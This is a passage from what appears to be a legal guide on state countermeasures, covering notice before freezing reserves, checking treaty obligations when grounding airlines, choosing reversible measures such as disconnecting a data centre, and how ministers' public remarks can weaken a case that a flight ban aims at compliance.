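If T gave advance notice of a freeze, H could move the money within minutes. In urgent cases T may freeze the reserves before giving notice and offering to negotiate, but it must still demand compliance first. T could make the demand in the morning and freeze the reserves in the afternoon, although H would argue that a few hours gave it no real chance to comply. The Chinese experts in Chen and colleagues' report would also require T to notify H during the freeze or promptly after it begins.

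### Common mistakes

Governments that act together often copy one another's measures without checking their own treaties. If T has an air services treaty with H and one of its allies does not, grounding H's airlines may be retorsion for the ally but a breach for T. Each of the twelve states needs its own legal advice, even if they send H a joint letter.

Another mistake is to choose a permanent measure when a temporary one would work. If T can make H comply by disconnecting a data centre from the network, T should not erase the data stored there. Dias explains that a state with several effective options must choose one with reversible effects.

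T's ministers can also undermine a good case by what they say in public. If the notice demands that H stop the agent, but the trade minister tells reporters that the flight ban will teach H a lesson or help T's own AI companies, H's lawyers will quote the minister. T will then find it hard to prove that the ban aims at compliance.
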